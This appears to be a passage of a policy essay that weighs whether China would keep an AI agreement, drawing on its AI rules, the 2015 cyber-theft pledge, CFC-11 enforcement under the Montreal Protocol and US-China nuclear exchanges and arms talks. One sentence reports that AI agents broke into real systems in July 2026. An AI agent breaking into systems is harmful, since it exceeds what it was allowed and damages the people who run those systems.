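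Sheehan and Singer make a stronger case that the concern is real. They think the frameworks are meant mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. TC260 released the 2025 version during China's annual cybersecurity week, when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. If Chinese worries about losing control of AI were expressed only for Americans to hear, they would be unlikely to appear in a technical manual for Chinese officials. But Sheehan and Singer also say China still gives more weight to development than to risk, in both its statements and its actions.

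The critics have trouble explaining the rules on companion chatbots and the mandatory standard on agents. The Party's hold on power doesn't depend on whether an app flatters lonely people, yet regulators accepted the loss of a popular feature to protect them. About the standard, the critics could reply that an AI beyond human control is also beyond the Party's control, and Sheehan and Singer agree that the Party fears this. But the safety measures would still be real, and self-interested motives tend to last longer than diplomatic ones.

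China's three annual frameworks have not led to any required test of whether a model can help with weapons. People who see real and growing concern in China can't easily explain this. The Cyberspace Administration can make companies wait, as it did in 2023 when it held up chatbot launches for months while it finished its rules. It has used that power to control political content and protect children, but hasn't required even a basic check on whether a model can help make a pathogen. Washington also leaves such tests largely to companies, so the omission reflects less badly on China, but it is just as dangerous.

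Chinese regulators seem to act first on harms they have already seen or that threaten the Party directly. In 2025 Chinese media reported that a chatbot had talked to a ten-year-old girl about sex and cutting her wrists, and the rules on AI companions followed a year later. AI agents broke into real systems in July 2026, and by September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, was calling for particular vigilance about such break-ins. Nobody has yet used a Chinese model to cause a major biological disaster, so this approach gives that danger a low priority. The approach works tolerably for harms that a government can correct after the first case, but that might not be possible with an epidemic.

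## Two Chinese promises whose keeping was measured, on hacking and on ozone

China's rules for its own companies aren't promises to anyone abroad, so they can't settle the claim that Beijing would sign an agreement and then break it. People who make that claim usually cite promises they say China broke, which may include Hong Kong's autonomy and China's commitments when it joined the World Trade Organization. Many of these disputes are partly about what China promised. For two promises, however, outsiders collected data on what happened afterward. One was a pledge not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and the other was a treaty obligation to stop making a gas that destroys the ozone layer.

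### The hacking pledge of 2015

In April 2015 Barack Obama gave himself the power to freeze the property of foreign hackers. By the end of August newspapers were reporting that his officials had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. In September, shortly before Xi's first state visit to Washington, Obama called the alleged Chinese hacking of American trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

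The two presidents announced on 25 September that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage (quoted in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*). They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious hacking, and senior officials were to meet twice a year to review how well they did so. *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015) reported that Obama still threatened sanctions against Chinese hackers who continued.

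The pledge didn't cover ordinary spying, so a Chinese hacker could break into the Pentagon without violating it. If he copied the design of a navigation system that both missiles and airliners could use, he violated the pledge only if the purpose was commercial, which the victim couldn't know. The word "knowingly" also meant that the United States had to show what Chinese officials knew, as well as what Chinese hackers did.

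### A decline that began before the promise

The best-known data on what followed come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, an American company that investigates computer break-ins for its customers. The report covers 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

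But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye gives several possible causes. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such case against officials of a foreign government. Xi was also bringing the army's hacking units under central control and punishing people who used state resources for their own ends. Break-ins fell further just before his visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

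The pledge therefore can't have caused most of the fall. If Xi was already reining in his hackers for domestic reasons, he gave up little by promising Obama that he would. He may also have been responding to American pressure before he put anything in writing, in which case the indictments and the threat of sanctions did more to reduce the hacking than the promise did. The data can't separate these explanations, because the reforms and the pressure came at about the same time.

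The break-ins didn't stop either. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups enter corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently preparing to copy them out. Others entered firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye saw no theft in those cases.

The blog emptywheel pointed out that FireEye's count might rise later, as companies called the firm in to investigate hacks that had started months or years earlier. One group in the study first entered an American software company in 2012 and was back in its network in 2014 and 2016. The count therefore tends to make the most recent months look better than they were. It also covers only Chinese groups, although the pledge bound both governments.

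### The accusations of 2018

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The US Trade Representative reported the same month that hacking for commercial gain had continued. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with breaking into companies that manage computer networks for other businesses, and using that access to steal from those businesses. Prosecutors said the men had worked with the Tianjin office of China's Ministry of State Security and the campaign had begun in about 2014. Beijing denied the charges.

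The simplest explanation is bad faith, that Xi needed to avoid sanctions during a state visit and made a promise he didn't intend to keep for long. If the prosecutors were right about the dates, at least one group with official backing had never stopped hacking.

A second explanation is that China reorganised its hackers. The army's units were numerous and easy to spot, and as they withdrew, the Ministry of State Security took over with fewer people who were better at hiding. FireEye had already described the threat in 2016 as smaller but "more focused, calculated, and still successful". This would explain why the count fell so far while the theft continued, but it doesn't excuse China, because the pledge covered the whole government.

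The most important case began before the trade war, which others blame for the theft because a government under heavy tariffs has less reason to honour a favour to the country imposing them. Security researchers described the attacks on network managers in April 2017, more than a year before Trump's main tariffs on Chinese goods began. The trade war may have made the theft worse, and it certainly gave American officials a reason to publicise it, because the Trade Representative was using Chinese hacking to justify the tariffs. But the charges in December came from prosecutors, who named the men and described specific break-ins.

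China probably reduced its commercial hacking for a year or two and then broke its pledge, which it may never have fully kept. This supports the sceptics, but it also suggests that the threat of indictments and sanctions had some effect on Beijing, at least while the threat seemed real.

### How scientists noticed a banned gas

The second promise concerns CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developing countries to stop making CFC-11 by 2010. China joined the treaty in 1991 and received more money than any other country from the fund that helps poorer members switch to safer chemicals.

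The decline of CFC-11 in the air slowed by about half after 2012, according to measurements at remote stations reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018). The decline should have sped up, because the stock of old foam and cooling equipment that still leaks the gas is shrinking. A slower decline doesn't prove that anyone has broken a treaty, because a change in the circulation of the upper atmosphere, where the gas breaks down, could have a similar effect.

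Two other measurements pointed to new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, as it does when emissions rise in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in CFC-11 also carried other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia, a pattern that hadn't appeared before 2013.

Montzka and his colleagues estimated that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Atmospheric changes might account for up to half of that increase. Old foam was unlikely to be the cause, since it would have had to start leaking much faster for no apparent reason. They concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again and not reporting it.

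To find out where the rise came from, Matt Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan that sample polluted air from the Asian mainland. They used wind data to trace the pollution to its likely sources, and reported in *Nature* in 2019 that eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world have no station near enough, according to *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) by NOAA, the American government agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks.

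### Why foam makers went back to CFC-11

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had meanwhile looked for companies using CFC-11 by buying chemicals online and testing them. Its report *Blowing It* (2018) presents evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces were using the chemical.

The campaigners attribute the use of CFC-11 to foam makers saving money, not to a decision in Beijing. China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, and a year later it began to phase out the chemical that many foam makers had adopted in place of CFC-11. Prices rose, and some manufacturers secretly returned to the banned gas, according to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024). Most of them were small or medium-sized firms scattered across the country, which made them hard to inspect.

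A government can therefore break a treaty without wanting to, because it has promised to control thousands of businesses that it can't watch. China still bears some blame. According to China Daily, its officials found 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, so they knew that some firms were cheating. Local officials may have had little interest in closing factories in their own towns, but the available evidence doesn't show whether any of them protected the producers.

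### From denial to enforcement

China first responded by attacking EIA. At a treaty meeting in July 2018, its delegation accused the group of spreading "baseless accusations" against a member country. The delegates were more polite about the atmospheric study, but suggested that scientists should warn governments privately before publishing so that enforcement could begin sooner. In August a Chinese diplomat wrote that inspectors had checked 19 foam makers and found one using CFC-11, and that six investigations were still open, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*.

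By November China had changed its tone, telling the other members that its monitoring system was "extremely weak" and inviting them to a seminar on enforcement. It had reason to cooperate beyond embarrassment, because the members had ordered a review that could lead to financial penalties for countries in breach, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*.

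UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) gives the Chinese government's own account of the crackdown. Officials found one illegal plant behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning and two more in unused factory buildings in Henan. They inspected 1,172 companies in 2018 but fined only six, for a total of 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000). In 2019 they posted inspectors at all 16 plants that produced the main raw material for CFC-11 as a by-product.

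Emissions then fell sharply. The table gives NOAA's figures in thousands of tonnes a year.

| | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global fall, give or take 30 percentage points. Scientists now expect little delay in the ozone layer's recovery if emissions stay down.

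The published raids alone can't explain the fall. Officials seized about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 in Henan, but EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases* puts illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. Most producers were presumably never caught but stopped because they feared they would be. Some may have stopped earlier for other reasons. Measurements of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China declined during 2017 and 2018, and the first raids that China reported were in July 2018. As with hacking, part of the improvement may have begun before the event usually credited with causing it.

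China has since tightened its rules. IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs* says inspectors are to use automated monitoring and compare data across agencies. But Yang notes that scientists detected rising levels of two other controlled gases in 2023 and 2024, and that China again came under suspicion.

### What the two cases mean for an AI agreement

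The ozone case is more encouraging, but it is a weaker test of whether China can be trusted, because Beijing gained almost nothing from the cheating. Safer chemicals were available, and other countries had helped pay for the change. The hacking pledge required China to give up something it wanted, since stolen trade secrets could help Chinese companies catch up with foreign rivals. A limit on frontier AI would require it to give up much more, so the hacking pledge is the closer comparison.

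Detection was also slow in both cases. Emissions of CFC-11 began to rise in about 2013, but the scientists didn't publish their evidence until 2018. The ozone layer could survive a five-year delay, but an AI agreement probably couldn't if David Sacks is right that America leads by less than a year.

The two promises also differed in what an accuser had to prove. The Montreal Protocol made China responsible for production on its territory, so scientists only had to show where the gas came from, not who had ordered it. Under the hacking pledge, Washington had to show that the Chinese government was involved or knew, and that the purpose was commercial. FireEye said it often couldn't tell how far the state directed a group, since Chinese hackers include soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. American complaints about distillation raise the same problem. An AI agreement would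 be much easier to enforce if it made each government responsible for any banned training run inside its borders, whether or not its officials knew.

That rule would be fairer for AI than it was for foam. Beijing could plausibly say that it hadn't noticed a workshop behind a seafood plant, but that claim would be much less plausible for a data centre that used as much electricity as a city.

### Broken promises on both sides

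Xi made another disputed promise on the day of the hacking pledge, saying that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. China later put missiles there. American officials say this broke the promise, while Beijing says that the missiles are defensive and that it may do as it likes on its own territory.

The United States has a poor record of staying in agreements. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. He has also taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement twice. Yang judges that China, by contrast, has generally complied with environmental treaties.

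Withdrawing openly from an agreement is less treacherous than secretly breaking it, because the other side knows and can respond. It can still do serious damage, particularly to China, which has fewer chips and would be slower to resume training if an AI agreement collapsed. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for a long notice period, or for limits that both sides introduce in small steps, so that neither loses much if the other leaves. American negotiators who worry about Chinese cheating should want small steps too.

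## Nuclear scientists' exchanges and the securing of nuclear material

In the 1990s, American and Chinese scientists tried to cooperate in small steps on nuclear weapons, a technology at least as sensitive as AI. Weapons designers from both countries visited each other's laboratories, then worked together on ways to prevent the theft of nuclear material. They held their most important joint demonstration in the summer of 1998, but the exchange ended within a year.

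### How the laboratories met

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives a detailed account of how the exchange began. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico from 1986 to 1997 and helped set up the exchange, so he isn't a neutral witness. He credits much of its beginning to Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University who first visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978. Few people knew that Yang was also close to China's bomb programme. In about 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former head of Los Alamos, to be the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, the desert site where China tested its weapons.

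Each side wanted to learn about the other. Agnew took pieces of rock home from Lop Nur for Los Alamos to analyse, because American scientists wanted to know how the ground there carried the shock of an explosion. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 had links to intelligence work. One of the three was Danny Stillman, who told an American court in *Declaration of Danny B. Stillman* (2001) that he had led the Los Alamos intelligence division until January 1992. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that only two of the five were weapons scientists but let all five in.

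The contacts became a formal programme in 1994. Yang brought Chinese weapons officials to three American laboratories that February, and Hecker went to China twice that year. The Soviet Union had recently collapsed, and Washington was paying to secure Russian nuclear material. Hecker wanted to know whether China had a similar problem. At a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing, he found security poor and in places nonexistent. He urged the US Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, to work with the Chinese. In July, Robert Einhorn of the State Department formally asked it to do so.

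### What the scientists could discuss

Hecker and his hosts wanted a broad programme that included basic physics and the safety of nuclear weapons. The State Department at first restricted it to arms control and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Prindle, who managed the China work at Sandia, another of the weapons laboratories, describes the rules in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). Officials from six American agencies oversaw the exchange but didn't take part in the scientists' meetings. Each country contributed its own work, and the United States sent China no money.

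One permitted subject was nuclear export control. In August 1997, 18 Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, in Sichuan, to a workshop on how American laboratories help officials decide which goods need an export licence. China issued new nuclear export rules that same week, so the workshop didn't cause them, but it may have helped the scientists see how they could help enforce the rules.

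Monitoring the nuclear test ban was more delicate. The treaty, which both countries signed in 1996, relies partly on instruments that detect ground vibrations, and analysts have to distinguish a nuclear test from an explosion in a mine. The Americans proposed a joint study of mining blasts in both countries, but two Chinese institutes declined. One considered the work outside its responsibilities. The other had conducted China's nuclear tests and feared that the data might reveal how powerful those tests had been, which was a reasonable fear given what Agnew had done with his rocks. Chinese scientists did agree to compare computer models of how material spreads through the air, which can help trace a release back to its source.

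The main project concerned the protection of nuclear material. Guards may stop outsiders, but a laboratory must know exactly how much material it has to catch a technician who takes home a few grams every week. For one week in the summer of 1998, the two sides demonstrated a complete system at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, near Beijing. The Chinese provided a vault, real nuclear material and instruments that could measure the material without opening its containers. The Americans provided sensors to guard the vault, a computer to display entries and alarms, and software to keep the accounts. Comparing the measurements with the accounts could reveal missing material.

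Neither military gained much from this work, because learning to detect missing plutonium does not help a scientist design a better warhead. Terrorists who stole plutonium could threaten either country, so both had a reason to secure it.

### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October it extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead. The committee completed a classified report in January 1999 and released a public version in May. It concluded that China had stolen secrets about seven American warheads.

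The committee blamed scientific contact as well as spies. Its chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design* lists "extensive interactions" with weapons scientists among China's methods of collecting information. The report also claimed that China had spent decades targeting the relatively open national laboratories, according to excerpts in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Congressional auditors had already found in 1988 that Chinese visitors to the laboratories had held unauthorised discussions on sensitive subjects, according to the Wisconsin Project (2017), which tracks the spread of nuclear weapons. One group of 11 had gone to the Livermore laboratory to discuss a type of fusion research useful for work on hydrogen bombs.

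But the formal exchange can't have been the source of what the informant revealed in 1995, because its technical workshops didn't begin until 1996. The looser visits of the 1980s and early 1990s are harder to rule out. The *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a paper from Livermore, says that contacts in the programme were subject to "elaborate controls" from the start. Livermore was defending its own work, but Prindle had described the same kind of oversight a year earlier, before the scandal.

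A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage from suspected Chinese espionage for the head of American intelligence. Hecker recounts that the panel found China had obtained classified information by spying and had probably used it to inform its own designs, not to copy American warheads. The panel called for a separate assessment of the drawbacks and benefits of scientific contacts. It didn't recommend ending them, and noted that they could improve nuclear safety.

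In March 1999 the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced the dismissal of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the laboratory. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised for his treatment. Hecker thinks Lee's security violations were serious, but says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

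Beijing's public defence was also unconvincing. Laris (1999) reported in *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data* that the Chinese government invited the press to watch a man download details of American warheads from the internet. The demonstration showed that some information was public, but it couldn't explain how China had obtained the classified material that Jeremiah's panel described.

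### Two words that kept the exchange closed

China ended all contact between its weapons scientists and the American laboratories, and American officials and Congress strongly discouraged further contact. Hu Side, a former head of China's main weapons laboratory, told Hecker in January 2004 that he wanted to resume the work. But the general in charge, Qian Shaojun, first required a letter from Washington saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial".

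Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, favoured resuming the exchange. He could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to the other two words, because the Cox Report had convinced officials that only China had gained. Qian insisted because many Chinese people had believed the report too, and scientists the country had honoured as heroes found that even friends and relatives thought they had copied their work from America. Barack Obama supported resuming the exchange when he ran for president, but his administration didn't provide the wording either.

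This history doesn't fully support either side of the argument about Chinese engagement. Beijing left the exchanges, then tried to resume them, and it asked for a statement that would have revealed no secrets. But it also let pride delay work that could have made its own weapons material safer. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed starting again with "less sensitive activities", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The weapons laboratories still haven't restored their old relationship.

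After the break, China's weapons scientists kept working with Russian weapons laboratories, as they had since the early 1990s. Hecker's review of Russian sources suggests that this joint work was mostly on science relevant to weapons, not on guarding nuclear material. The United States lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese programme and gained little obvious protection.

### The locks that Washington wouldn't share

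At Lop Nur, Chinese specialists asked Agnew for help with permissive action links, which are coded locks on nuclear weapons. Soldiers can't arm a locked weapon until they receive the code, which their superiors keep elsewhere. The lock would stop a thief from using the weapon, or an officer from using it to start a war on his own.

Agnew passed on the request, and by his account Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow such help. He thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument also looks weak. The treaty forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and forbids helping countries without such weapons to get them. A lock isn't a weapon, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough for the treaty to count it as a nuclear-weapon state.

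A better argument for refusing was that locks could let a government keep its weapons ready to launch. A government that has no locks and doesn't fully trust its missile crews can keep the warheads in a guarded store, far from the missiles. A rogue colonel then has nothing to fire, but the government needs hours or days to prepare an attack. With reliable locks, it can put the warheads on missiles spread around the country, ready to launch within minutes. An unauthorised launch becomes less likely, but the other side has more reason to fear a sudden authorised one, and in a crisis it may feel pressure to strike first.

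Other safety features create the same difficulty. Scientists at Los Alamos concluded in 1994 that Chinese weapons probably lacked two features that American designers valued. One ensures that an accidental explosion at a single point in the weapon doesn't set off a significant nuclear blast. The other is a conventional explosive that is much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash. China seemed to rely instead on strict rules for handling its weapons. A government with safer warheads could relax those rules and move the weapons more often.

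China's last nuclear tests also mixed safety with military improvement. In October 1994 the scientists at Mianyang told Hecker that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. China conducted one at Lop Nur that week, without his knowledge. Zhang has since reported that the test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. But the scientists' explanation had some basis, because China says that its final test, in July 1996, demonstrated the safer explosive.

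The case for sharing was stronger for locks than for safer warheads. An American engineer could explain how a lock worked in principle without saying anything about the bomb inside, whereas advice on preventing an accidental nuclear blast could help a designer understand how to produce a deliberate one. Washington could have explained the principle and left China to build its own locks. Refusing may not have achieved much, since by 1994 Los Alamos suspected that Russia had helped China with locks.

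AI could present a similar choice, since a commander will be readier to use a military system once engineers have made it more dependable.

### From the Olympics to a training centre

Cooperation on protecting nuclear material picked up again because civilian institutes took it over. In 2005 American laboratories held another demonstration at the institute near Beijing. Arian Pregenzer's *Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China* (2011) describes how the two countries kept working together to secure nuclear and radioactive material under an agreement on peaceful technology.

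Much of the effort went into preparing for the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Hospitals and factories use radioactive material that can't produce a nuclear explosion but that a terrorist could scatter with ordinary explosives. The two countries improved security at 11 facilities near the Olympic venues and removed thousands of radioactive sources from 13 sites. Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first told him that nuclear terrorism wasn't a problem in China. He needed several visits and workshops to persuade them that it was, and the approaching Games gave them a practical reason to act.

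In 2011 the Obama administration and the Chinese government agreed to create a centre for training and research on nuclear security. It opened in Beijing's Fangshan district on 18 March 2016 and trains people from the wider region as well as China. American and Chinese specialists also cooperated on converting small Chinese-built research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria so they no longer needed weapons-grade uranium. Removing that fuel prevents its theft, and neither the United States nor China had to reveal anything about its own arsenal.

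Hecker has visited China about 40 times since 1994 and says that security at the first institute he saw has changed dramatically. He believes that China's military sites have also benefited, because civilian specialists passed on what they had learned. But he says he can't be sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because the Americans lost direct contact with it. The evidence of improvement is therefore weakest for material from the weapons programme, where a theft could do the most damage.

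Official cooperation has since stopped. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, says "strategic competition" between the countries derailed it, without blaming either one. Both countries have made contact harder. After 2013 Beijing severely restricted foreign travel by the Chinese experts who attended Hecker's workshops. A recent congressional report accused the U.S. Energy Department of allowing research collaborations that help China's military. An article on the New Paradigms Forum, an American policy site, argues that Beijing uses its civilian nuclear industry to make foreign partners dependent on China.

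American and Chinese experts met at the Fangshan centre in July 2026 as part of a series of unofficial talks that began in 2018. Thorpe, writing for NTI, sees the talks as proof that the two sides can still find plenty to agree on. The experts can exchange ideas, but they can't give an American inspector access to a Chinese vault or commit either government to anything.

### Why some of the work succeeded

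The scientists made the most progress when the subject was narrow, the main danger came from third parties, and the knowledge had little military value. The vault demonstration and the preparations for the Olympics met all three conditions. The study of mining blasts failed because it might have exposed a military secret, and Washington never allowed the exchange to cover weapon safety.

Keeping the exchange narrow also had disadvantages. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the 20,000 people at the Chinese weapons laboratory worked on protecting nuclear material and related problems. The others wanted to collaborate on physics. The US government gave up contact with most of the people it wanted to know better by restricting the exchange to safe subjects. The restrictions also failed to protect the programme in 1999, when politicians were unwilling to distinguish between a workshop on vaults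 and the theft of a warhead design.

It is also hard to be certain that an exchange has no military value. Hecker thinks the Chinese visitors were less interested in specific secrets than in how American laboratories trained people and organised research. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines. No rule on classified information could have prevented the visitors from learning this, and a sceptic could fairly count it as a drawback of letting them in.

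Hecker thinks the better security outweighed that drawback, and for the work on guarding material he is probably right. The cooperation didn't require either government to trust the other's promises about its arsenal, because neither had agreed to limit anything. It is therefore a useful precedent for sharing AI safety methods, but not for a cap on AI development. An exchange on AI safety would be less vulnerable to a scandal like the one in 1999 if both governments published its rules and what each expected to gain at the start. General Qian was still asking for a statement of the expected gains years after the nuclear exchange had ended.

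## Nuclear arms talks and crisis hotlines

The scientists' exchange didn't ask either government to limit its weapons. Washington has often asked Beijing to negotiate about them, and Beijing has almost always refused. China has also kept American officials waiting for an answer to their calls during dangerous incidents. Sceptics often cite this record when they argue that China won't cooperate on AI, and much of it supports them.

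### Why China won't negotiate over its arsenal

China had about 620 nuclear warheads in July 2026, according to an estimate by the Arms Control Association, an American research group, quoted in Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites*. The United States has about 5,000, including more than a thousand retired but not yet dismantled. Beijing has traditionally said that the countries with the largest arsenals must make deep cuts before it will discuss limits on its own.

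A limit that would suit both the United States and China is hard to design. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads until it expired in February 2026. The same cap would let China more than double its arsenal, so Washington would gain little from it, while a lower cap for China would make its nuclear inferiority permanent.

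A small force also depends more on secrecy than a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy nine in ten of those the enemy can find. If the enemy can find them all, ten survive, and missile defences might stop most of those. If it can find only half, 55 survive. A country with 1,000 missiles would still have 100 left even if the enemy could find them all. New START required both sides to declare their missiles and admit inspectors, which was a modest sacrifice for the United States and Russia but could be a serious one for China.

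China has said since its first test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first. A country that keeps this promise needs its missiles to survive a nuclear attack, which gives it another reason to hide them. Beijing argues that such promises do more for peace than counting warheads, and in 2024 it proposed a treaty in which the five recognised nuclear powers would make this promise to each other. The United States won't make it, because it protects allies such as Japan partly by keeping open the option of using nuclear weapons first. Each government prefers the kind of agreement that would require the least change from itself. China's proposal also has the problem that nobody could verify the promise.

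China's reasons are weakening as its arsenal grows. The Pentagon estimated it at just over 200 warheads in 2020 and now expects more than 1,000 by 2030. But Beijing also distrusts the talks themselves. Jonathan Czin, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese officials see arms control as an American trap to contain them, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Chinese state media said much the same about Amodei's essay.

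### The limits it accepted and the talks it stopped

China has accepted some nuclear limits. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, which was fairly easy because the treaty let it keep its weapons. The treaty also obliges members to pursue disarmament talks in good faith, and China's decades of refusing talks are hard to reconcile with that obligation.

The 1996 nuclear test ban was a bigger concession. By then the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, so a ban preserved a large American lead in knowledge gained from testing. China signed anyway, after finishing the tests it most wanted. A country facing a limit on AI might rush to complete a large training run before the limit took effect. Still, the test ban is evidence that China will sometimes accept the same limit as a country that is ahead of it, though neither country has ratified the treaty.

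From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese experts discussed nuclear strategy in a Track 1.5 dialogue, which serving officials attended unofficially. It never became the regular government dialogue that Washington wanted. Officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but in July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it had put off further talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments have not held another such meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

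This is strong evidence for the sceptics. A war over Taiwan is probably the most likely way for China and the United States to end up using nuclear weapons against each other, yet Beijing stopped the nuclear talks because of a dispute over Taiwan. It treated the talks as a favour to Washington that it could withdraw.

### An accusation that outsiders can't check

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of testing nuclear weapons in secret. The main allegation is that China set off a nuclear explosion equivalent to ten tons of TNT at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. Beijing denied the accusation, according to Interfax's Russian-language report on the secret consultations.

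If true, the charge is very damaging, because China could have gained from the test and had a good chance of escaping detection. The treaty's international monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tons, 50 times the alleged size, according to Kommersant's Russian-language summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, and the missing American and Chinese ratifications are among the obstacles to that.

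The charge is unproven so far, and the United States, which made it, also has an interest in the matter. Trump said in October 2025 that he would order American tests to resume if China and Russia didn't stop theirs. A year later the American mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

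The dispute arises partly from how the negotiators wrote the rule. They banned every nuclear explosion, however small, but no instrument can detect them all. A country can cheat by setting off explosions too small to detect, and a rival can make accusations about such explosions that nobody can refute. An AI agreement could avoid some of this trouble by covering only training runs large enough for outsiders to detect, though it would then permit many smaller ones.

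### What the two sides discussed quietly in 2026

American and Chinese officials talked about the alleged test in 2026 on the sidelines of larger meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. They discussed ways to reduce nuclear risks but not limits on weapons. The Americans proposed seismic instruments and radiation sensors to monitor testing. Lianhe Zaobao explains that if all five recognised nuclear powers adopted such measures, Washington could watch China more closely without appearing to single it out.

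The Americans also want earlier notice of missile tests. A notice gives the type of missile, launch area, direction of flight and time window, so that radar operators don't mistake a test for an attack. China seems reluctant, although it has had an agreement with Russia on launch notices since 2009. Its concern for secrecy therefore can't fully explain its reluctance with the United States.

The two governments may also have discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, which would partly restore what the scientists lost in 1999. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reports that a source told CNN the Chinese had raised the idea first. Senior Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association a few days later. Both accounts are anonymous, and the Chinese officials may have denied a real offer because publicity had made it awkward.

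### Lines that nobody answered

A hotline needs a working connection and someone at the other end who is authorised to speak. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and its operators exchanged test messages every hour. The United States and China agreed on a line between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. The difficulty with these lines has usually been reaching someone authorised to speak, rather than the equipment.

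In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington said it was a mistake. Jiang Zemin, then China's president, didn't speak to Bill Clinton by telephone for a week. Two years later an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged surveillance plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. The American ambassador, a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, spent hours trying to reach somebody in authority. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

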